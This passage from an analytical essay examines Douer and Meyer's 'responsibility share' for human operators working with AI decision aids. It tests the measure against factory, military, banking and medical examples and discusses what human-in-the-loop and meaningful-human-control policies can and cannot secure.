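| Is never wrong | 12.5% | 55% | 100% | +12.5 points |

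Unlike the responsibility share, the last column separates all five operators. The same measure would also have been informative about the students. The weak judges with the strong aid had a responsibility share of 46%, but their decisions were about three points less accurate than the aid's alone.

The comparison also has weaknesses, because its result depends on which outcome is measured and what the operator is compared with. For the weapon operator with rare vetoes, the share of correct decisions rises by only 0.05 percentage points even if every veto is right. Her value is clear only if the outcome measured is attacks on friendly aircraft, which would happen once in 2,000 objects without her and never with her. Similarly, an operator who does better than always following the system may still do much worse than a colleague with more time. Still, an organisation can choose the outcome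 and the point of comparison openly, and people can argue about those choices.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin tried their method on a system that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. A weaker AI model classified an image itself when it was confident and otherwise passed it to a stronger AI model, which stood in for a doctor. Sharing the work lowered the system's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, to 0.831, from 0.896 when the stand-in decided every case. They treat the drop of 0.065 as the blameworthiness of introducing the shared system, although their definition requires a probability and an F1 score isn't one.

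They then sorted the system's 158 errors. 73 were avoidable because the stand-in would have been right. The other 85 would have happened anyway, and the weaker model had referred only two of those for help. The method's rules assign these two errors to the doctor and the other 156 to the AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism.

This follows from what would have happened otherwise for the 73 avoidable errors, but not for the 83 that the stand-in would have made too. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin acknowledge this and appeal to the standard that a responsible AI should always consider whether asking a person could help. That is a claim about duties, so it concerns role responsibility, not causal responsibility. It may be a sensible rule for a hospital, but more than half of the errors in the test fall under it, and measuring influence could not have revealed it.

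### Situations that change

The responsibility share also assumes that the operator and the aid stay the same over time. In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer (2023) extend the approach to decisions during which conditions change. They base their model on "causation strength" and look at how far an aid moves a person from her original position, which is closer to the question of what she would have done without the aid.

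They find that an aid needs high sensitivity to influence people much, but that an operator who is good at the task will probably keep to her own view however good the aid is. This describes the infallible operator more plausibly than a share of 55% does. An aid would have no influence on her decisions, whether or not it usually agreed with her.

Saad and Meyer also warn of a "Responsibility Cliff". For some combinations of operator and aid, a small decline in the operator's ability, for instance from fatigue, greatly changes how much the aid influences her and therefore her causal responsibility. Similarly, in the original model, the weapon operator's optimal share fell from 11% to about 0.2% when haste reduced her d' from 1 to 0.5. A designer who measured an operator's share at the start of a shift could therefore be badly wrong about her share at the end.

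People's behaviour also depends on how a system presents their role. In *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, Saad and Meyer (2025) report an experiment in which 400 participants tended to contribute less when they supervised automation that made the decisions than when it advised them. The original model gives the same share for both arrangements if the operator has the same evidence and always responds in time. The experiment suggests that this equivalence holds only for ideal operators, and that the choice between approval and veto may change real operators' influence even if they never miss a deadline. When Saad and Meyer adapted the model to include how a system presents the automation's role, its predictions generally matched what participants did.

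### A single past decision

An average is no use for a single past decision, so Douer and Meyer provide one measure for the evidence and another for the action.

The evidence measure compares the estimate based on all the evidence with the aid's and the person's separate ones. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The person's share is

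distance from the combined estimate to the aid's / (distance from the combined estimate to the aid's + distance from the combined estimate to the person's)

In their example of the ignored alarm, the chance of a signal was 72% based on the aid's answer alone, 1% based on the person's own observation alone and 8% based on both. The combined estimate is a distance of 0.58 from the aid's estimate and 0.16 from the person's, which gives the person a share of 79%. That share is high even though the aid is the better detector on average, with a d' of 2 compared with the person's 1.5.

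This measure gives the infallible operator a share of 100%, as one would hope, because her own evidence settles every case and the combined estimate always matches hers. But it describes how an ideal person would have combined the evidence, not what the actual person did with it, so someone who made that observation and then decided by tossing a coin would also get 79%.

Measuring a person's share in a single past decision also requires an inquiry to find out what that person saw. Douer and Meyer suggest applying their measures to the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over 2 billion dollars to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its risk systems. The bank could work out how reliable its warnings were, and perhaps how well employees detected fraud without them. But to apply the measures to this particular warning, it would also need to know how strong the responsible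 employee's evidence was at the time. The employee may not remember this accurately, and has a good reason to remember the evidence as strong.

The measure of an action's reasonableness compares the action's expected payoff with that of the best one available. In the example, a correct decision gains 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a missed signal loses 20. With an 8% chance of a signal, accepting the aid's report has an expected payoff of −8.4 and rejecting it has one of 7.6. The person's rejection therefore scores 100% for reasonableness, even though there was a signal. This is a useful protection against judgment in hindsight, which Hawley blamed for the reprimand after the second Patriot accident.

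The scores of other actions are less dependable. The formula is

reasonableness = e^(expected payoff of the action − expected payoff of the best action)

and an exponential of a difference changes when the units change. Accepting the report would have been worse by 16 points. If the same inquiry counted payoffs in tens or hundreds of points, the facts and the ranking of the actions would stay the same, but the score would not:

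| Unit of payoff | Difference in expected payoff | Reasonableness of accepting the report |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 16 | Almost 0% |
| Tens of points | 1.6 | 20% |
| Hundreds of points | 0.16 | 85% |

The same choice could therefore make an employee look reckless or nearly blameless, depending on whether the bank calculated in dollars or in thousands of dollars. The best action always scores 100%, so the measure can still identify a decision that nobody should criticise. To use it for anything else, an inquiry would have to fix the scale before looking at the case. Economists who use this kind of formula often estimate a scaling factor from how consistently people choose the better of two options. An inquiry could do the same with a record of similar decisions by competent staff.

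## Whether a low share shows that the policies fail

Douer and Meyer's conclusion about policy could be right even though their formula has flaws. They do not number the steps of their argument, but it amounts to this:

1. Meaningful human control requires people to have some causal responsibility for the outcomes.
2. The responsibility share measures causal responsibility.
3. A system can comply with the policies and still leave its operator with a share near zero.
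4. So complying with the policies does not secure meaningful human control.
5. So the policies are misleading and cannot direct decisions about how to involve people.

The first step requires only "some" causal responsibility. An operator with a share of 2% has some, so strictly speaking the argument only covers systems with a share of exactly zero, like the one at the cheese factory. To cover the weapon operators with shares of 2% or 11%, the first step would have to require a substantial amount of responsibility, and Douer and Meyer do not say how much.

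Douer and Meyer also treat two kinds of policy as one. An army can comply with a rule that requires a human in the loop by employing someone who approves everything. But if meaningful human control requires causal responsibility, a weapon that leaves people with none violates a policy of meaningful human control. The weapon they analysed complied with the American and British policies of the time, which called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and for human control, without the word "meaningful". Their argument is therefore strongest against rules that require only a person's presence or approval. They can still make a separate objection to "meaningful human control", that it is vague because designers have no agreed test for it.

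### Control from outside the loop

The share describes the operator, who may not be the person in control. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), several people, levels of a hierarchy and even organisations may divide oversight between them. Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends weapons that run without human input after launch, arguing that commanders can control them meaningfully by setting limits beforehand. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", where people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them. On this view, meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop.

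One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or launch it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be. The commander can also choose which sensors must agree before the weapon attacks, and load a list of markings so that it never attacks anything that bears them.

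Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the weapon attacks 87.5% of the tanks it meets and 12.5% of the farm vehicles. If it meets 20 tanks and 80 farm vehicles by day, it attacks an average of 17.5 tanks and 10 farm vehicles. If it meets the same 20 tanks at night but only 4 farm vehicles, it attacks just as many tanks but an average of only 0.5 farm vehicles. The commander prevents 95% of the wrongful attacks by sending the weapon at night. Yet the human share is zero in both cases, because the record of what the weapon sensed and selected fully determines what it attacked. The formula gives a share of zero to anyone who acts only through the machine, however much they influence what it does.

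A share of zero therefore doesn't show that people lack control, unless they have to exercise it at the moment of firing. Wood thinks this requirement would be a disguised ban, and would also rule out missile defences that armies have used for decades.

Wood also distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has decided, from "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to defer to the machine's judgement. Software that recommends targets is the typical example of the second kind, because the person sees the recommendation first and it influences everything they then consider. A soldier who approves a computer's targets one by one may therefore have less control than a commander who can't recall a weapon after launch. This supports Douer and Meyer's doubts about the person in the loop, but for Wood control depends on whether the system carries out the person's own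 decision, which their formula leaves out.

Wood's idea of control is broad. In Wood's view, someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control over the gun and is using that control criminally. By the same standard, a commander who sends the anti-tank weapon to a busy building site could have meaningful control over it, so "meaningful human control" would not distinguish careful uses from reckless ones. Wood does require users to know a system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, which is more helpful to a designer. The defence also assumes that everyone acts in good faith, excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and does not recommend that armies use such weapons.

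Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes a harder case in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. In July 2026 a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone was flying without any link to the operators when it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators had selected a category of target but had not selected who would be killed.

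Wood could answer that commanders were reckless in choosing the weapon and where to use it. That is plausible, but an investigator would need evidence, and if jamming cut the drone's link, it may be impossible to find out what its sensors detected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted for unforeseeable deaths. Limits set in advance can therefore give a commander real control over where a weapon is used without making anyone accountable for the deaths it causes.

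### People who are there for other reasons

Lawmakers may also want a person in the loop for reasons other than control. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine possible reasons. Correcting the machine's mistakes and taking over when it fails both require influence. But a regulator could use people to slow a system down, for instance by requiring someone to approve each trade in a market where computers trade at high speed. Even if that person approved every trade and had a share of zero, the rule would have worked. A person can also be there to explain decisions, to link the system to its users, to preserve a job, or to show that somebody has done something.

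Dignity is a harder reason to assess. Some people think it is degrading for a machine alone to make an important decision about a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish two versions of this idea. In the strong version, a human decision-maker makes the process more humane just by being human, so a share of zero is no objection. In the weaker version, the decision-maker has to do something for the person affected, such as hearing about their circumstances. A share of zero is a serious objection to this version, because a loan applicant gains little from explaining her circumstances to a clerk whose decisions never depend on them.

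Accountability also depends on what the person can do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price think it may be legitimate to hold someone responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these, the person may be only a "liability sponge" who soaks up the blame, much like Elish's moral crumple zone. A low share is a reason to check whether the person has them, but it can't determine the answer. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin describe a framework in which causality is one of nine factors in responsibility. The others include role, knowledge, capability and intent.

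A policy can serve these other purposes without securing control, but that doesn't refute the claim that meaningful control requires causal responsibility. Crootof, Kaminski and Price complain that policymakers rarely say what they want the person to do. When they don't say, nobody can tell whether the policy has worked.

### What survives with a better measure

The share does not measure causal responsibility, since a coin-tosser gets 100% and an operator who never makes a mistake can get 55%. But much of the argument still holds if we instead compare the system's results with and without the operator's own judgement. The ideal operator at the cheese factory makes no difference to the results, and the ideal inspector with a d' of 1 adds only 0.3 percentage points to the accuracy of an aid with a d' of 2.3. So by this measure too, a person can make the final decision and hardly affect the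 outcome.

The argument fails if causal responsibility means what a person had the power to bring about, because both of these people could have overruled every recommendation. People normally count such a power as control. For example, a driver on a straight road is in control of the car even while she has no reason to turn the wheel.

Power alone isn't enough, though. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports a proposal that overseers are effective if and only if they have causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The bank clerk with 30 seconds per application has the power but lacks the knowledge. None of these conditions refers to how often someone intervenes, so an overseer could meet them all and have a share near zero. If this is the right account of meaningful control, the share measures the wrong thing, but Douer and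 Meyer are right that authority is not sufficient.

### Why a share might be low

Douer and Meyer's near-zero results assume a rational operator who knows exactly how good the aid is, shares its designer's values, and works with an aid about three times as sensitive as she is. They call the assumptions about the operator's rationality and knowledge a best-case scenario. Real operators may keep a larger share, as the students in Douer and Meyer's laboratory did. That larger share doesn't help the case for the policies, because the students did worse than the aid would have done alone.

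A low share may also just mean that the aid is usually right. If half the items in a factory are defective and the aid misclassifies one in 1,000 of both the defective and the sound items, an operator who ignores the aid and is never wrong has a share of 1.1%, hardly more than that of a colleague who approves every recommendation. But if the aid malfunctioned, her decisions wouldn't change, while the colleague would approve every new error.

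Douer and Meyer (2023) note a similar problem with their measure for single decisions, where a person can have a low score even when her own evidence would have led to nearly the same estimate. They therefore advise investigators to report the two distances used in the calculation as well as the final ratio. Investigators also need to report the average share alongside other figures, such as how well the operator does without the aid.

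### A rule that is not enough

Even if compliance doesn't secure meaningful control, the policies may still guide design. A driving test doesn't guarantee safe driving, but it keeps some people off the road. A rule that requires a human in the loop likewise forbids both the veto version and the bounded version of the loitering munition. The rule is crude because it treats an operator with ten seconds the same as one with two minutes, but an engineer can follow it.

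Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. Crootof, Kaminski and Price report that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person reviewed. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve people in every finding of fraud. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so human review may not explain the whole gap in error rates. But a rule requiring a human in the loop would have excluded the design with the worse record, and the errors that remained after review show that the agency should have done more than add a reviewer.

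A rule can also assign duties, such as choosing reviewers, training them and giving them enough time, and a court or an auditor can check whether those duties were met. The AI Act's duties for deployers are of this kind and don't depend on measuring how much each reviewer changes outcomes.

The charge that the phrases mislead has better support. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes the promise of a human in the loop as one of AI developers' most popular answers to public concern. It also notes that when regulations exempt systems in which a person plays a role, organisations have an incentive to claim that a person is involved without explaining what that person does. Green, who reached a similar conclusion about government algorithms, proposes regulating them mainly through institutional oversight instead of human oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide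 evidence for any form of human oversight it proposes. It would then need approval through a democratic public review. People could stay in the loop wherever the evidence supported it.

### Three options and a fourth

Douer and Meyer expect future weapons to outperform people at critical tasks, including telling combatants from civilians. They conclude that society will have to either accept fully autonomous systems and give up the demand for a human in the loop, or limit the development and use of automation. The intermediate option is to keep a person beside ever more capable machines, but that person may be there only to satisfy a regulation. Douer and Meyer add that people in this role may lose motivation, or interfere too much in an attempt to stay involved, and that either reaction would probably make the system worse.

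Removing a person from a decision can be less drastic than it sounds. Douer and colleagues calculate that the cheese factory would lose nothing on average if alerts started the flushing automatically. The operator would still connect the pipes from the milk lorries, inspect faults and call maintenance. For weapons, removing the operator leaves control with whoever sets the limits, which is acceptable only if the limits work as well as Wood expects.

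Limiting automation by building worse aids would be perverse, because it would raise both the operator's share and the number of mistakes. It makes more sense to limit where people use good machines, as the Red Cross proposes for autonomous weapons.

A fourth option is to give the person a task or evidence that the machine lacks. Douer and Meyer say that people have a significant share only when they supplement or exceed what the machine can do, for example through an independent source of information. Crootof, Kaminski and Price give the example of a system that calculates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can correct the result.

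The doctor's share might still be low, like that of the weapon operator who rarely vetoes. If the system recommends an operation for 500 of 1,000 patients and she cancels only the ten operations on patients who refuse transfusions, her share is 7%, but her role is not nominal. The fourth option is therefore an alternative to removing people, limiting machines or keeping people for show, but a designer who looked only at the share might not recognise it.

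It may not last, because the hospital could add a question about transfusions to the system's intake form. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes a more general argument of this kind, drawing on policing. With a narrow tool, a person decides whether the output makes sense in a wider context. General-purpose AI takes over the analysis, and checking that analysis properly uses up the time that automation was meant to save. The paper therefore calls human-in-the-loop oversight "conceptually incoherent" for many such tasks. That goes too far, since a police force could check the riskiest tenth of the analyses thoroughly and still save time on the rest, though it would give up some of the savings and leave most analyses without a full review.

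In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for keeping human judgement in ground combat. He led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised his men to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were among the wounded. Even so, he wants people to make such decisions and machines only to inform them. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers must infer which from context. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered settings, such as high altitude or the open ocean.

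Ramos's own mistake does little to support his case. He had the final decision, but all his information misled him, much as the screen misled the Patriot crew, even though the sky is supposedly a simpler setting. He thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between his sources, giving him evidence he lacked. His disagreement with Douer and Meyer is mostly empirical. Ramos believes that machines can't replace human judgement in close combat, whereas Douer and Meyer think machines will almost certainly become better than people at recognising civilians. Neither side reports a test comparing people with machines. The answer could differ between a city street and the open sea, and it could change with each new generation of machines.

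### A strong claim and a weaker one

Douer and Meyer state their conclusion more strongly in the abstract of their 2018 paper than in the discussion. In the abstract, they write that broad policies "are misleading and cannot truly direct decisions" about involving people, while in the discussion they write only that "simplistic demands" for a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile".

The strong claim is wrong if it means that the phrases are useless. A human-in-the-loop rule excludes some designs, and a person can serve a purpose in a system without changing many of its decisions. A calculated share near zero doesn't show otherwise, because the aid may be very good, or the calculation may leave out the commander who set the limits.

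The weaker claim is that a system can comply with a phrase such as "human in the loop" without giving anyone real influence, so the policies need a further test. The example of the hurried clerk shows this without relying on the responsibility share. British law already goes some way towards such a test, because the regulator asks whether a reviewer can make a real difference to the result. An organisation still has to find out whether its reviewers can. *Keeping an Eye on AI* suggests judging oversight by whether it makes harms rarer or less severe, including any harms that the overseers themselves introduce.

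## Using the share to decide what people should do

Douer and Meyer offer their model to designers and regulators as "an additional tool" for comparing designs. The factory inspection task is a good place to try it because all the inputs are known. In that task, a correct decision earns 1 point, rejecting a sound item loses 1, and accepting a defective one loses 2.

### The procedure

Douer and Meyer start with a drawing of who knows what and who decides. In the factory, it would show that the operator sees the aid's answer and the item's length, and that her decision is final. Making the drawing can expose a bad design before any calculation. For example, an engineer might want to replace the operator's view of the item with the aid's own measurement because it is more precise. The operator would then judge as well as the aid, but from the same evidence. She would do best to agree with it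 every time, so she would add nothing and her share would be 0.

The designer next estimates the probabilities. For an existing system, the designer can calculate the simple version of the share from a log of recommendations and decisions. The log doesn't show how well operators would judge without the aid, so the designer also needs a trial in which operators classify items whose condition is known, under realistic time limits. Operators should give their own answer before they see the aid's. The designer can then check the model's assumption that the two don't tend to be wrong about the same items.

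These figures give the best attainable share, which an operator would have by using the aid optimally, and the actual share, which is based on what operators do. A large gap between them is a reason to look at the training or the display.

Some of the inputs will be guesses, so the designer should vary them and see whether the answer changes. At the cheese factory, Douer and colleagues relied on the operators' own untested estimate that they could tell correctly 90% of the time whether a container was empty. With the factory's costs and its very reliable alerts, climbing up to check would be worthwhile only if the operators were right more than about 99.8% of the time. The best attainable share would therefore still be zero if the true figure were 80% or 99%.

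### Comparing designs

The last step, comparing designs, requires a measure of results as well as the share. The table gives the average points per item for several ways of running the inspection, all using the strong aid (d' = 2.3). The points in the laboratory rows are approximate because they assume that the students had no bias towards accepting or rejecting items.

| Who decides | Responsibility share | Points per item |
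|---|---|---|
| Operator who always obeys the aid | 0% | 0.700 |
| Weak judge (d' of 1) who uses the aid optimally | 12% | 0.707 |
| Weak judges in the laboratory | 46% | 0.62 |
| Judge with independent evidence as good as the aid's, used optimally | 47% | 0.838 |
| Strong judges in the laboratory, who had such evidence | 60% | 0.77 |
| Machine that combines both kinds of evidence | 0% | 0.875 |

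The third and fourth rows have almost the same share, but the third is the worst result in the table and the fourth is the second best. The weak judges in the third row had a high share because they distrusted an aid that was better than they were, while the ideal judge in the fourth has one because she knows things the aid doesn't. A designer who saw only the shares could not tell these situations apart.

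The points also measure each person's value to the factory. The factory should pay for an ideal weak judge only if she costs less than the 7 points she adds per 1,000 items are worth, or if she is useful in some other way. Giving her independent evidence would add much more value. The strong judges did better than the aid alone, even though they used it imperfectly.

The last row complicates this advice because, if the new evidence comes from an instrument, the factory could do even better by connecting the instrument to the aid and not using an operator. Independent evidence is a reason to involve a person only when the machine can't easily get it, like the doctor's knowledge that a patient refuses blood transfusions.

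The ranking also has to hold when the inputs contain errors. If the trial showed only that the weak judge's d' was between 0.7 and 1.5, her best share could be anywhere from 2% to 31%. But her best result would lie between 0.700 and 0.745 points, still well below 0.838, so the designer could choose confidently between the two designs without knowing the share precisely.

### Why a minimum share would backfire

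No regulator or developer appears to have used the share to set a rule or choose a design. The only published application to a working site seems to be the cheese factory, where Douer and Meyer themselves demonstrated the measure with a colleague. If a regulator adopted the measure, the obvious rule would be a minimum share for every operator, such as 50%.

The judge with excellent independent evidence would fail this test, because her share is 47%. The factory could pass it by buying a worse aid. With an aid whose d' is 1, a weak judge who uses it optimally has a share of 69% but earns only 0.382 points per item.

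The factory could instead keep the good aid and tell the operator to reverse 11% of its answers at random. Her share would rise to just over 50% and her result would fall to 0.50 points. A bank could do the same by having its clerks reverse loan decisions at random, which would be unfair to the applicants and give the clerks no more control.

Lowering the minimum doesn't fix this. At 40%, the judge with independent evidence would pass, but so would the weak judges in the laboratory, who did worse than the aid alone. A judge could also pass by reversing about 8% of answers at random, and any minimum above zero can reward random decisions in this way.

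### What a rule could ask for instead

A regulator could ask for evidence of what information the operator has that the AI lacks, how often she overrides the AI, and how often her overrides are right. The last is the most informative because, if all mistakes are equally bad, the operator and the AI together do better than the AI alone exactly when more than half of her overrides are right.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a related result. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person always keeps an answer when both agree on it. Then the two together are more accurate than either alone if and only if the person is right more than half the time when she overrules the AI.

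They also counted decisions in seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The override figures in the table follow from those counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Override rate | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 29% | 45% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 21% | 41% |
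| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 22% | 37% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 16% | 48% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 21% | 60% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 15% | 74% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 28% | 69% |

The override rate alone is a poor guide to the result. Clinicians overrode the AI about equally often when looking for small-bowel inflammation and for colorectal lesions, but they made the AI's results slightly worse in the first task and much better in the second. A rule that required a certain override rate would have treated both tasks the same.

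Judging by the counts that Campagner and colleagues report, clinicians in the four failures did badly mainly because they stuck to wrong first answers when the AI was right, much as the weak judges did in the laboratory. The paper instead describes these failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in those four studies, clinicians whose first answer was right when the AI was wrong stuck to it at least 84% of the time. A rule telling such clinicians to challenge the AI more often would probably make their decisions worse. The evidence is limited because five of the seven AI systems were simulated, and both of the real ones were among the successes.

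When some mistakes are worse than others, the pass mark for overrides should not be fixed at half. In the factory, accepting an item the aid has flagged gains 2 points if the operator is right and loses 3 if she is wrong, so these overrides are worthwhile only if more than 60% are right. Rejecting an item the aid has passed gains 3 points or loses 2, so the threshold is 40%. A regulator would have to set the pass mark according to how bad each kind of mistake is, and might give more weight to public harm than the company would.

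Override accuracy can also take a long time to measure. The bank clerk who changes 1% of recommendations would have to handle 10,000 applications to produce 100 overrides, and the bank could never check whether her refusals were right. An operator who is there for a rare failure may have no overrides to count, so the evidence would have to come from planted errors or simulated emergencies.

Requiring operators to write down their own answer before seeing the system's would make much of this easier, since auditors could then make the same counts as in the medical studies. It would also show when an operator has no basis for her own answer, as with the clerk who sees only a score. But writing an answer takes time, so the requirement would be impractical for someone with ten seconds to approve a strike.

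### When people and AI do better together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse on average than the better of people or AI alone, although they did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of the studies used older kinds of AI that classify or predict, much like the factory's aid.

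In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. An organisation that doesn't run this test either can easily conclude that its reviewers are improving the AI's work when the AI is actually improving theirs.

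Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the factory calculation, where the operator added most when she knew something the aid didn't. But the finding is only a correlation, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, so some of the underlying data may be wrong.

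People may do better in real jobs than these averages suggest, because experiments give them little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study gave people 30 cases, no practice, and no information about whether their answers were right. When people got explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the person and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did about 0.3 standard deviations better, although the margin of error includes zero.

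No study in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else may explain the difference. Feedback is evidently not enough by itself, because the students in the factory experiments got it after every item and the weak judges still did worse than the strong aid. That aid gave no explanations, and Berger and colleagues found no clear benefit from feedback in studies without explanations. A designer could reasonably try feedback and explanations together, but should measure the result before relying on it.

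### Other tools for assigning roles

These measurements don't show why the person is there. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that weapons policies rely on meaningful human control or appropriate judgment to reduce risk, although people can exert control over AI in various ways. Policymakers therefore need to classify these ways before they can write rules that anyone can act on. PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where Davidovic works, describes a version of this classification that separates the purpose of involving people, the type of involvement, and its target, meaning what the policy governs.

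For the factory, the purpose could be to catch the aid's mistakes, the type could be a decision on each item, and the target would be the aid's classifications. Override accuracy is then the right measure. If a bank instead wants its clerk to listen to applicants, her accuracy at spotting bad risks matters less. Identifying the purpose, type and target helps a designer choose a test, but the designer still has to run it.

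Chiodo and colleagues base their three kinds of interaction, from monitoring to repeated consultation, on a model from computability theory. They treat the system as a computer that can pause to ask an outside source, here a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and stopping the machine does not count as a result. By this definition, the operator who can only approve or block a munition's strike is only monitoring the munition. The factory operator makes one real choice at the end, because she can reject an item the aid passed as well as accept one it flagged.

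An engineer can check this from the design before anyone has used the system, which is an advantage over the share. The scheme can also identify a system that asks many questions and ignores the answers. But it puts the weak judge and the judge with excellent evidence in the same class, so it can't replace a trial. It also leaves out what people can manage in practice, as Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge. For example, twenty yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of about a million options, but people can use only the questions.

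Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch, which they call constitutive and corrective involvement, helps a designer decide what should happen when nobody responds. They also divide corrective involvement into three roles, based on when it happens. A person can step in during operation, review past decisions and adjust the system, or set limits in advance and revise them as results come in. The second and third roles may suit a system too fast for anyone to supervise live.

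Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the machine, which bears directly on the factory calculation. The answer can change over time. A clinician who has worked with a warning system for years may come to assess risk in line with the system's warnings, which makes her less able to notice its mistakes. An operator may therefore contribute less independent evidence in her fifth year than in the trial, so the designer should repeat the trial from time to time. *What it takes to control AI by design* (2026) proposes designing systems so that people keep learning alongside the machine, which might slow this decline if they don't learn only from the machine.

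Taking part in a process also conflicts with overseeing it. An inspector who decides on every item cannot easily notice that the aid has slowly become worse. Baum and Laux suggest having someone at a different level of the organisation look at overall patterns. In the factory, this could be a quality manager who has a sample of items tested thoroughly each month and can withdraw the aid if its error rate rises. Her responsibility share would be zero because she would not change the decision on any single item, but she could prevent more mistakes than an inspector who checks every item.
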